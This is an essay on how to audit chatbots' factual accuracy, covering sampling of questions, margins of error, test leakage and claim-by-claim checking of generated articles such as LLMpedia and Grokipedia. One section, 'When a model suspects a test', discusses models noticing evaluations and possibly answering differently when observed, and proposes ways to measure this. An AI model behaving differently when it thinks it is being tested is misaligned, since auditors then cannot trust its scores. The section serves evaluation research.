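The language gap appears to predate the 2026 study. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* also reported a difference in accuracy, in an earlier test that put the same 25 questions to five leading models in both languages. But in the 2026 study the gap nearly disappeared for the leading questions, with the models rejecting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. An auditor who had tested only well-known election rumours might have concluded that Spanish speakers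 were getting equally good information.

De la Fuente and colleagues used an API for every model except Muse Spark, which they questioned by hand on Meta's website, so the scores are a less reliable guide to the public products. This matters less for the language gap, because each model received both versions of a question through the same route. The researchers also asked each question only once and chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, so the 71% is not an estimate for the whole country.

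Claude did much worse than ChatGPT in this study too, with 64% of English answers accurate and complete. That matches IFPG's result, but it doesn't settle Anthropic's objection, because both audits tested Claude at least partly through an API.

Error rates from different audits are even harder to compare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. That is more than twice IFPG's 14%, but the two audits used different questions and partly different sets of chatbots.

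### Follow-up questions

A chatbot user who gets a vague answer can ask again, as a library patron can. Testing only the first answer may therefore miss improvements and new errors in later answers.

Bot Mutiny also describes NPR's own test. Posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in many cases including a remark that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. An auditor who stopped after the first answer would have reported that all five refused.

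In *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* (2023), Katie Lai, a music librarian at McGill University in Montreal, gave ChatGPT 58 questions that people had emailed to her library. One person wanted a book that McGill did not own. ChatGPT first offered general advice. Lai then added that the user was a McGill student, and finally told ChatGPT to answer as a McGill librarian. The last answer said correctly that the library did not have the book. The follow-ups made the answer sound more authoritative, but the free version of ChatGPT could not check the catalogue, so it had probably just repeated what the user had written.

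Follow-ups can also expose an invented fact. ChatGPT's answer to a question about Beethoven's fifth piano concerto mentioned two private performances, in Vienna in 1809 and Prague in 1811. When Lai asked for the source, ChatGPT cited the notes to a recording. It withdrew the claim after she asked for details.

An auditor should write follow-up questions in advance, such as "Are you sure?" and "Where does that information come from?", and use the same ones for every product. Otherwise a tester who already knows the answer may steer one chatbot towards it and not another. The auditor should also score the first and last answers separately, because many users will never ask a second question.

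### Librarians as a comparison

Lai's test is now mainly of historical interest, since she used the free ChatGPT of February 2023, which could not search the web. Only nine of the 58 answers were entirely correct. Another 28 mixed correct and incorrect information, and 21 contained nothing correct.

Lai also graded each question's complexity by how much effort and expertise it would require of a librarian. Only two questions were at the hardest level she assigned and three at the easiest, and neither complexity nor type of question had a statistically significant association with accuracy. Her figures therefore do not establish her conclusion that ChatGPT was weak on complex questions. Lai graded the answers alone and suggested that later researchers add a second grader and compare ChatGPT with library staff.

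In one of her examples, somebody was looking for a Mozart quintet that a friend had heard on the radio, supposedly performed by the Menuhin Ensemble at McGill. ChatGPT invented a student ensemble of that name. A library staff member guessed that the friend had heard the name of Anthony McGill, a clarinettist, and found a recording of him playing the piece. Without the staff member's answer for comparison, a reviewer might have concluded that the question was too muddled for anyone to answer.

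In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2024), Yang and Mason compared ChatGPT's answers with those of librarians at Rider University in New Jersey. They drew 30 questions at random from the library's log for June and July 2023, about a third of the questions it received in those months, and judged both sets of answers on accuracy, relevance and friendliness. The librarians did much better, mainly because ChatGPT lacked information about the library's policies and practices.

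The random draw makes this a fair test of whether ChatGPT could have replaced that desk in 2023. But the librarians had local information that ChatGPT lacked, so the test does not show that they knew more about the world. Scoring questions about local rules separately from general ones would show whether the librarians' advantage came from local information or general knowledge.

A follow-up from Rider tested four chatbots but had no librarians' answers for comparison. Shen (2026) reports in *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* that Whitfield and Yang used 28 logged questions and scored the answers for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Gemini came first with 592 of a possible 1,120 points (53%), though the chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy. Without a human score, we can't tell whether 53% is poor or whether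 the questions were so hard that a good librarian would have scored 60%.

Shen points out that both graders worked at the library and might have been biased. Shen also notes that they did not say when they collected the answers, so a reader can't tell which version of Gemini scored 53%. The auditor should record the date and the model name shown on the screen.

Librarians' answers can also serve as the answer key, as they did for 216 clinical questions in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025). This saves work, but the librarians then score 100% by definition, and a chatbot gets no credit for correcting them. To compare the two fairly, the auditor needs an independent key and graders who don't know which answers came from people. Blind grading of librarians is practical, as reviewers showed with chat transcripts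 from two university libraries in *Comparison of Librarian and Patron Ratings of Synchronous Chat Interactions* (Owens).

Using logged answers also avoids testing staff without their knowledge, but some of those answers may be out of date. If a library changed its opening hours in 2025, a correct reply from 2023 would now look wrong. The auditor can leave out questions whose answers have changed, or ask current librarians to answer the same questions with their usual tools.

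### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often output remarks that a conversation may be a test. If such a model also answers differently in those conversations, an auditor may not get the answers that ordinary users get, even when using the public product and a fresh account.

A model that says it suspects a test may not answer more accurately. Library staff in Weech and Goldhor's experiment did slightly better when they knew they were being tested, possibly because they tried harder. A chatbot might run more searches or abstain more often, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both its training data and the pages it finds. Suspicion could therefore make more difference on questions that need a search than on simple ones the chatbot can answer from memory.

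Weech and Goldhor's design is easy to adapt. The auditor asks each question many times in new conversations, and half of the conversations open with a sentence saying that this is a test of accuracy. If the two halves differ in accuracy, abstentions or number of searches, the announcement has had an effect. That effect may differ from what happens when a model writes, without being told, that it may be being tested.

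To check whether a model answers differently when a question looks like a test, an auditor can ask for the same fact once as a multiple-choice question and once in the words of somebody who needs to know, such as "I've just moved to Ohio, can I still vote?" Any difference in accuracy could also come from the format, since a list of options makes guessing easier. Giving both versions the same options would remove that advantage. It would be less reliable to compare answers in which the model's output mentions a possible test with the rest. An oddly worded question might cause both the mention and a wrong answer, and the public product may not display the text in which the mention appears.

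## Choosing topics and questions, and how many

An auditor can sample the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by numbering its articles and having a computer pick 200 at random. Every article has the same chance of selection, so the auditor can estimate the error rate of the whole encyclopedia and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. A chatbot has no list of articles to sample, so the auditor has to find a substitute, and two reasonable substitutes can give very different scores for the same chatbot.

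### Four substitutes for a list of articles

One option is to draw topics from an existing list, such as the titles of Wikipedia's articles. Anyone can repeat the draw, and the list includes obscure subjects an auditor would never think of. But it leaves out everything that has no article. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted 7,917 names of people, companies, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots. They found no Wikipedia page for 52% of the names, and the 15 models they tested made more unsupported statements about those names than about the others. A sample of Wikipedia titles would raise a model's score by missing these harder topics, but lower it by including many obscure ones that hardly anyone asks about. The auditor can't tell beforehand which effect is larger.

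A list of titles also doesn't contain any questions, and auditors increasingly have a language model write them. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tried such questions on a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. They had a Google product generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected another 322 by asking students what they had recently needed to know.

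| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single fixed page with the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Share for the three most-used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Right page among the first five found | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last two rows cover only the 165 student questions whose answer was on a fixed page. On those questions, a program that always returned the same five popular pages would have scored 54.5%, and the chatbot's search did no better. The slowest of three search methods also looked best on the generated questions, although it had no advantage on the students' questions.

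Copying the way people write solves only part of this problem. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, had a model generate 22,066 questions about British government services in the style of online forum posts. The model wrote nine questions for each page of the government's website, so a topic's share depends on how many pages the site has on it rather than how many people ask about it. The researchers say that this reflects the site's structure and is not sampling bias, but it has the same effect on an estimate of how often citizens get a correct answer.

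Logged questions show what people ask, but the companies that run the chatbots hold most of the logs, and even their own figures have gaps. For example, OpenAI's usage data for September 2026 cover only individual ChatGPT plans, so they probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

Most messages in a log are also of little use for an accuracy audit. *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of 3,077 real queries, found that people seek information in about 40% of their messages to chatbots. Of those queries, 60% call for interpretation or judgement rather than a short answer that a grader could check. That leaves about 16 short factual questions in every 100 messages. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers checked 50 conversations and found only 12 replies with factual claims. At that rate, an auditor who wants 400 such replies would need to read nearly 1,700 conversations.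 Nine of the 12 replies contained an error, but with so small a sample the true share could be from about 43% to 95%.

The questions that remain are often unclear. Among 1,000 logged queries in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), 40.4% were strings of keywords and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. One of the Warsaw students wrote "Timetable?", which has no single right answer. An auditor who discards such questions makes grading easier but no longer tests the chatbot on what people type. Zhao and colleagues removed names with more than one meaning and names for which they found no usable web page. The names without a usable page may well be the ones a model is most likely to invent something about.

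Experts can write clear questions with known answers, and they know which mistakes matter. But they tend to ask about what interests them, and nobody knows what chance any other question had of being included. Librarians and researchers judged Hernon and McClure's questions to be typical of those that reference desks receive. But in Whitlatch's sample of real questions, only 7% were factual questions for coursework or research, the main purposes of an academic library. *LLMpedia* (2026) similarly points out that language models can get almost everything right on a fixed set of questions while large areas of their knowledge remain unmeasured.

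Experts also can't reliably judge which questions will be hard for a model. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes results for 22 models on a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An auditor therefore can't rely on experts' labels to get a balanced mix of easy and hard questions.

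The auditor can also let the model propose the topics. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an article from memory about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on. Evidence supported 94.0% of the statements in articles one link away from Bush, 80.3% at three links and 56.0% at six, though most of the rest were unverifiable rather than false. So the score depends on how far the auditor follows the links. Comparing models is also difficult, because three models that started from Bush shared only 7.3% of their subjects. This method can reveal topics that no auditor would have thought of, but some of them may not exist, and it leaves out any subject the model doesn't mention.

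An auditor can combine these substitutes by drawing common topics from a log and obscure ones from a list of titles, but then has to decide how much each group counts towards the final score.

### Weighting the topics

Suppose that the auditor divides the topics into groups. If *a*ₖ is the accuracy in group *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that group, with all the weights adding up to 1, the overall accuracy is

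*A* = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

The table applies this formula to two imaginary chatbots.

| Topics | Share of users' questions | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | 93% |
| Middling | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Obscure | 5% | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy weighted by use | | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy with equal weights | | 76.7% | 82.7% |

For chatbot X, weighting by use gives 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 55% = 90.8%, which is the chance that an answer to a typical user's question is correct. Equal weights give (95% + 80% + 55%)/3 = 76.7%, the average accuracy over the three kinds of topic, which matters more to a researcher who often asks about obscure subjects. Someone who saw only the use-weighted figure would think the two chatbots equally good, although Y is 15 points better on obscure topics.

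Hubbertz's objection that the choice of questions determines the score is much weaker if an auditor publishes the accuracy for each group of questions, because readers can then apply their own weights. Readers more worried about harm than frequency could give medical and legal questions extra weight. In *WildSEEK*, more than a third of the queries concerned fields where a wrong answer could be risky.

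The auditor needs enough questions in even the smallest groups to publish a useful score for each. If the auditor divides 300 questions in proportion to use, only 15 will be about obscure topics, and X's score of 55% on those topics could be off by about 25 points either way. With 100 questions in each group, this margin shrinks to about 10 points. The margin for the overall score weighted by use grows only from 3.1 to 3.6 points, so the much better information about obscure topics is worth the small loss of precision.

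Weights based on use also go out of date. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after the release of a new image generator in April 2026. The auditor should therefore publish the weights with their date.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample will differ somewhat from the full set of questions. If a chatbot answers a share *p* of *n* independently drawn questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval is

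*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a chatbot that scores 80%, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 questions, 3.9 with 400 and 2.5 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula usually makes the margin much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a chatbot answers all 42 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a chatbot that is wrong on 7% of questions would have about a 5% chance of getting all 42 right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small samples and provide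 software for them.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which gives Hernon and McClure's result as 62% plus or minus 4.8 points. But their 390 answers came from only 15 questions, which their proxies asked at 26 libraries. Many of the libraries will get a hard question wrong, so the answers to it partly repeat the same information.

To allow for this, an auditor calculates the design effect, the factor by which the grouping increases the variance of the score:

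design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers to each question and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0, one library's answer to a question doesn't help predict how the others will do on it. If *ρ* is 1, the libraries all get it right or all get it wrong. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.2 = 6. The 390 answers are then equivalent to 390/6 = 65 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 12 points.

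The true accuracy on questions of this kind could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 74%. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the margin would be 7 points with 0.05 or 16 points with 0.4. Answers from the same library may also resemble one another, which would add a little more uncertainty.

The right margin of error depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the publication that NIST's report summarises. The margin for the exact questions can be small because the auditor doesn't generalise beyond them. Two models may differ clearly on a fixed set of questions but show no clear difference in the wider population. The 55 percent rule was a claim about factual and bibliographic questions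 in general, so it needs the wider margin.

### Asking a chatbot the same question many times

An auditor can easily collect 1,000 answers by asking a chatbot 20 questions 50 times each. If the chatbot always gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong, *ρ*, the correlation in correctness between answers to the same question, is 1, and the 1,000 answers give no more information than 20 would. If it is equally likely to answer every question correctly, *ρ* is 0, and a repeat is as informative as a new question.

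Most chatbots probably fall in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes *ρ* one third. A question asked four times then counts as two independent questions, and no number of repeats can make it count as more than three. The 1,000 answers to 20 questions would count as about 58 independent questions. For a chatbot that scores 80%, the margin would be about 10 points, not the 2.5 that the simple formula gives.

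Repeating a run is still useful because it takes little extra work once the answer key exists, and it guards against reading too much into one result. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Different questions can overlap in the same way. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error. On a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, allowing for the repeated problems nearly doubled it. The EBU's 2,709 answers came from 30 core questions, about 90 answers to each. Even a *ρ* of 0.05 would raise the margin for its headline figure of 45% from 1.9 points to 4.4.

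Qiu (2026) checked this reasoning on real test results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu gave a small model sets of 100 mathematics problems. Some sets used 100 templates, and others used ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. An auditor who writes ten similar questions from each of ten encyclopedia articles runs the same risk.

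The correlation was about 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a value from another test applies. A test with very few groups contains too little information to estimate its own correlation. Qiu found that a small pilot or earlier results from the same test usually gave a good estimate. The auditor can therefore ask 15 or 20 questions several times in a pilot before deciding how to divide the budget between new questions and repeats.

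### What 42 matched pairs can show

Comparing two sources on the same questions is more precise than comparing scores from separate samples, because a topic that is hard for one source is often hard for the other. The auditor takes the difference in scores on each question and calculates the margin of error from the spread of these differences.

Nature's comparison had 42 such pairs, and Wikipedia averaged 0.93 more reported errors per article than Britannica. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, the margin is 1.96 × *s*/√42, or about 0.3*s*. Assuming *s* is 3 errors, the margin is 0.9 and the interval runs from almost zero to 1.8. On that assumption, 42 pairs are just enough to suggest that Wikipedia had more reported errors on such topics, but too few to show whether the gap was trivial or nearly two errors per article. They are also too few to support separate conclusions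 about physics or biology, because with seven pairs in each of six subjects, the margin for each subject would be at least 2.2 errors.

The margin also covers only random sampling error. Nature's staff chose the topics themselves, and no formula can correct for a choice that happened to favour one encyclopedia.

When graders mark each answer simply as right or wrong, 42 questions reveal even less. Suppose that exactly one of two chatbots is right on 30% of the questions. The auditor then needs a true difference of more than 20 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. More generally, Miller's sample-size formula gives approximately

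*n* = 7.85 × *d*/*δ*²

where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one chatbot is right and *δ* is the difference that the auditor wants to detect. With *d* at 30%, detecting a difference of three points takes about 2,600 questions, and with *d* at 10%, about 870.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a three-point difference between two models' scores. The example contains an error, and its assumptions give about 730. It also assumes that the auditor knows each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. An auditor who asks each question once doesn't know this, and would need about 3,600 questions under the example's other assumptions. So 1,000 is a reasonable minimum for comparing similar chatbots, but a test of that size may miss a three-point difference.

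### How often tests of language models report uncertainty

Few tests of language models report a margin of error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a team of 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

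The sampling was often weak too. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Such data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues cite a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

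These percentages are estimates. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa, which is only moderate. The review also left out tests that companies published without peer review, and it covers nothing after 2024. But 16% is so low that reviewer disagreement or a few years of improvement probably wouldn't overturn the main finding. Readers comparing two published scores will often have to work out the margin of error themselves, which they can do only if the paper reports the number of questions and how many of them share a source.

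### When test questions leak

All these calculations treat the questions in a test as a sample of others like them. That assumption fails if a model has learned the test itself. A chatbot that has learned the answers to an auditor's 400 published questions may do well on those 400 and no better than before on others. Learning a fact such as the capital of Montana from training data is different, because any user might ask for it.

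The leaked text can be an exact copy of the questions, a near-copy or something derived from them. *Test of Time* (2025) explains that most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check for leaks directly and have to look for indirect signs. They can reword the questions and see whether the score falls, or compare scores on questions published before and after the date when the model's training data end. Neither method proves much alone, since reworded questions may be harder to understand, and a model that answers from memory can't know about events after that date.

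Leakage can happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when a test becomes popular, developers keep the methods that improve its score, so models gradually become better suited to that test. When researchers gave models new problems like those in one widely used set of school mathematics problems, the models did markedly worse than on the originals.

A chatbot with web search can also find the test while answering it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal a test's name or question numbers, pages that contain the passage behind a question, and pages that give the answer outright. This scheme needs some adjustment for an accuracy audit, because a chatbot that finds the government web page behind a question has done what a good reference librarian would do. But the result is worthless if the chatbot finds the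 auditor's answer key. The auditor should therefore save the addresses of the pages the chatbot opened, where the product shows them, and exclude any answer that drew on a copy of the test.

The usual protection is to keep some questions secret. Majithia and colleagues published three sets of questions and kept a fourth private. NIST (2026) has begun to offer developers tests on hidden data in a closed environment. An auditor of a public chatbot can't keep questions as secret, because every question goes to the company's servers. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to check whether the questions were fair. A workable compromise is to publish the rules for choosing questions and a few examples, then release the full set once the auditor has stopped using it.

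## Checking generated articles claim by claim

A grader can mark a short answer right or wrong as a whole, but a 900-word generated article may contain dozens of statements, most of them true and a few invented. In a claim-level check, the auditor splits the text into single factual statements, finds evidence about the subject, and labels each statement by whether the evidence supports it. The auditor can then report the share of statements that are supported, whereas Nature's comparison reported only the number of errors.

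The sentence "Galileo came from Pisa, died in 1642 and dropped weights from the Leaning Tower" contains three claims. A good biography will support the first two and, if it reports Lane Cooper's research, contradict the third. The sentence is false as a whole, but two-thirds of its claims are true. An auditor who also counted "Pisa has a Leaning Tower" as a claim would get three-quarters, so scores are comparable only if the auditor splits every text the same way.

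### From two labels to three

Saeed and Razniewski, whose LLMpedia project is the largest example of the method here, trace that method to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia and labels it supported or not supported. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the search for evidence to Google with SAFE. SAFE can check claims about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but an open web search also returns poor pages.

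VeriScore, which Yixiao Song and colleagues published the same year, leaves out opinions and other statements that nobody could verify. It also adds a third label, "unverifiable", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. With only two labels, a claim that Wikipedia contradicts gets the same label as one that Wikipedia doesn't mention. In LLMpedia's main sample, a two-label check would have reported about 32% of claims as "not supported", although the evidence contradicted only 1.2%.

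### An encyclopedia written from memory

Between January and March 2026, Saeed and Razniewski had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each, and all three wrote smaller sets on chosen topics. None of these models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, so their scores don't measure what current chatbots can do.

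To extend the encyclopedia beyond its first article, on Vannevar Bush, the model marked names that could have articles of their own. A program removed repeated names, and the model then discarded general terms such as "engineer". A further step merged different names for the same thing, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". The remaining names became the next subjects. GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70 million links, but only about 1.06 million led to new subjects.

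Checking every article would have cost too much, so the researchers drew samples. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article. Each claim had to name the subject and state one fact. The limit keeps the work manageable, but GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 words, and GPT-4.1-nano selected which claims to extract. If it tends to select prominent facts, such as a person's profession, over minor details, the articles will look more accurate than they are. Extracting all the claims and drawing ten at random would be safer.

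A program then looked for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording couldn't bias the search towards pages that agreed with it. The first source was Wikipedia's article on the subject. The second was up to three pages from elsewhere on the web, chosen with the help of a list of 133 sites that the researchers had scored for quality. Britannica's site scored 100 and the health site WebMD 72. The selection was looser than the list suggests, because the cut-off was 60 and any unlisted address ending in .org, .gov or .edu received 70 points by default, even though anyone can register a .org address.

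GPT-4.1-nano also graded the claims. It was instructed to call a claim refuted only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with the claim. For example, the claim that a school opened in 1920 would be refuted by a page giving the year as 1850, but it would be unverifiable if the only evidence was that the school is in Paris.

To check the grader, a human annotator looked at 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label, and agreed with 87.9% of them. Agreement was lowest for refuted claims, at 81.8%. The annotator saw each verdict before accepting or rejecting it, which probably raised the agreement. The published figures also conflict, because 81.8% agreement means that the annotator confirmed 27 refuted claims, but the paper gives the annotator's total for that label as 24. The check shows that the grader's verdicts were usually reasonable, but it is too weak to use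 for adjusting the results to account for the grader's mistakes.

### Four rates from three labels

If an article has *N* claims, of which the grader labels *n*ₛ supported, *n*ᵣ refuted and *n*ᵤ unverifiable, then

precision = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ᵣ)

true rate = *n*ₛ / *N*

false rate = *n*ᵣ / *N*

unverifiable rate = *n*ᵤ / *N*

Saeed and Razniewski calculate these for each article and then average over articles, so a long article counts no more than a short one.

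One of GPT-5-mini's articles is about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to Saeed and Razniewski's later paper on LLMpedia's public website, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims extracted from the article and did not settle the other six. The article's precision is therefore 100%, its true rate 40% and its unverifiable rate 60%. Other web pages supported five of the six unsettled claims. "True rate" is a misleading name for the share of supported claims, because a claim can be true even if the chosen evidence doesn't support it.

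The table shows the results for 1,000 articles drawn at random from GPT-5-mini's million.

| Articles checked | With usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, against Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| All, against other sites | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Those not on Wikipedia, against other sites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

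The share of claims supported fell from 94.0% one link from the Bush article to 56.0% six links away. These figures come from separate samples, and the first covers only ten articles, so the fall from 84.6% at two links, based on 184 articles, is more dependable. The refuted share never rose above 2%, while the unverifiable share grew from 4.0% to 43.0%. Missing Wikipedia articles cannot explain this change, because the rates cover only subjects that have one. The unverifiable share may have grown because Wikipedia says less about obscure subjects, or because the model invents more about them.

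The choice of subjects also affects comparisons between models. On subjects all three models had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. In samples drawn separately from each model's articles, the figures were 8 to 15 percentage points lower. That drop is larger than the gap between GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, so an auditor who wants to rank models should have them write about the same subjects.

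Another test gives reason to doubt the low refuted rate. It compared different ways of instructing GPT-5-mini and included 500 articles produced with the same settings as the main encyclopedia. The grader found 4.5% of claims in those articles refuted and 6.0% unverifiable. The articles came from a much smaller encyclopedia, so their subjects were probably better known, but even the articles closest to Bush in the main study had at most 2% of claims refuted.

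### What the unverifiable label hides

In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski argue that the model is producing true claims that the evidence doesn't cover, rather than inventing them, because the refuted share stays low as the subjects become more obscure. In their paper on the website, they write more cautiously that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

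The cautious reading is better because many made-up claims are almost impossible to refute. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, credited the journalist Bill Adair with an award from Manhattan College. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, wrote that he never won it. Because biographies don't list awards that people didn't win, a grader following LLMpedia's rules would find nothing that contradicts the claim and would call it unverifiable. A model with a low refuted rate therefore seldom contradicts the record, but it may still make things up often.

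If the grader's other labels are correct, the accuracy of the claims checked against Wikipedia lies between 68.4%, if every unverifiable claim is false, and 98.8%, if every one is true. With *q* as the share of unverifiable claims that are true, the accuracy is

*A* = 68.4% + *q* × 30.5%

Saeed and Razniewski compare the 68.4% with GPT-5-mini's score of about 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and conclude that such tests overstate how reliable long texts are. But every MMLU question has an answer in the key, so none of that score depends on unverifiable claims. If 71% of the unverifiable claims are true, *A* is also about 90% and the gap disappears. Web pages supported five extra claims in the conference article, which shows that *q* can be high for a single article but is weak evidence about a million articles.

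An auditor can estimate *q* by drawing 100 unverifiable claims at random and having people look for evidence in books, archives and foreign-language sources. If 60 turn out to be true, *q* is 60%, with a margin of about 10 points. Accuracy would then be about 87%, with a sampling margin of only 3 points, because the unverifiable claims make up less than a third of the total. The checkers would still be unable to settle some claims, but the range for accuracy would be much narrower than 68% to 99%.

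Of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, 122 also had no usable web pages, so the researchers left them out of the rates. Subjects the model had invented would be especially likely to fall into this group. If all the claims about those 122 subjects are counted as unverifiable, and the web results are used for the other 311, the share of supported claims for the whole sample of 1,000 falls to about 57%.

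### The comparison with Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too liberal. According to Lawfare, it began with roughly 885,000 articles and later grew to more than six million. Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia topics that Grokipedia also covered, downloaded Grokipedia's articles on 24 February 2026, and had GPT-5-mini write about the same topics from memory.

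| | GPT-5-mini | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Supported by other sites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by other sites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

With Wikipedia as evidence, GPT-5-mini's 6.9-point lead is too large to be due to chance. The published spread of scores between articles implies a margin of error of about 2.7 points, or less if both systems tend to do badly on the same topics. With other sites as evidence, the lead is 2.9 points and the margin of error could be as large as 2.8.

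Even the larger gap is hard to interpret because the articles differed in length. Grokipedia's were 3.7 times as long, but the grader took at most ten claims from each article. A longer article probably contains more details that Wikipedia leaves out, which would make more of its claims unverifiable but not less accurate. Grokipedia's higher refuted rate is harder to explain by length, since it was more than double GPT-5-mini's with both kinds of evidence.

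Rates per claim also don't show how many refuted or supported claims a whole article contains. If the ten claims are typical and both encyclopedias make about the same number of claims per word, a Grokipedia article contains roughly eight times as many refuted claims as GPT-5-mini's article on the same topic, and more than three times as many supported ones. Somebody who wants a quick, safe overview is better off with GPT-5-mini's shorter article, while a researcher who will check everything may prefer Grokipedia's longer one.

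The comparison doesn't show that writing from memory is more accurate than writing from retrieved pages, because the two encyclopedias used different models. Grokipedia's methods are also secret. Saeed and Razniewski infer that it retrieves pages, partly because one published article contained traces of the model's tool calls.

### Why similarity is not accuracy

Several researchers have compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia by measuring how similar their texts are. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 1,811 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics. One of their measures turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and calculates how closely the lists match. The average score was 0.825, where 1 is a perfect match. They state that their measures do not capture factual accuracy. Changing a correct date from 1922 to 1921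 in a copy of a long article would introduce an error but barely lower the similarity score.

In their larger study, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found two distinct groups that the average obscures. In 34% of the pairs, the Grokipedia article closely resembled Wikipedia's. In the other 66%, the Grokipedia articles differed considerably, were longer on average, and had 21 references per 1,000 words, compared with 35 in Wikipedia's.

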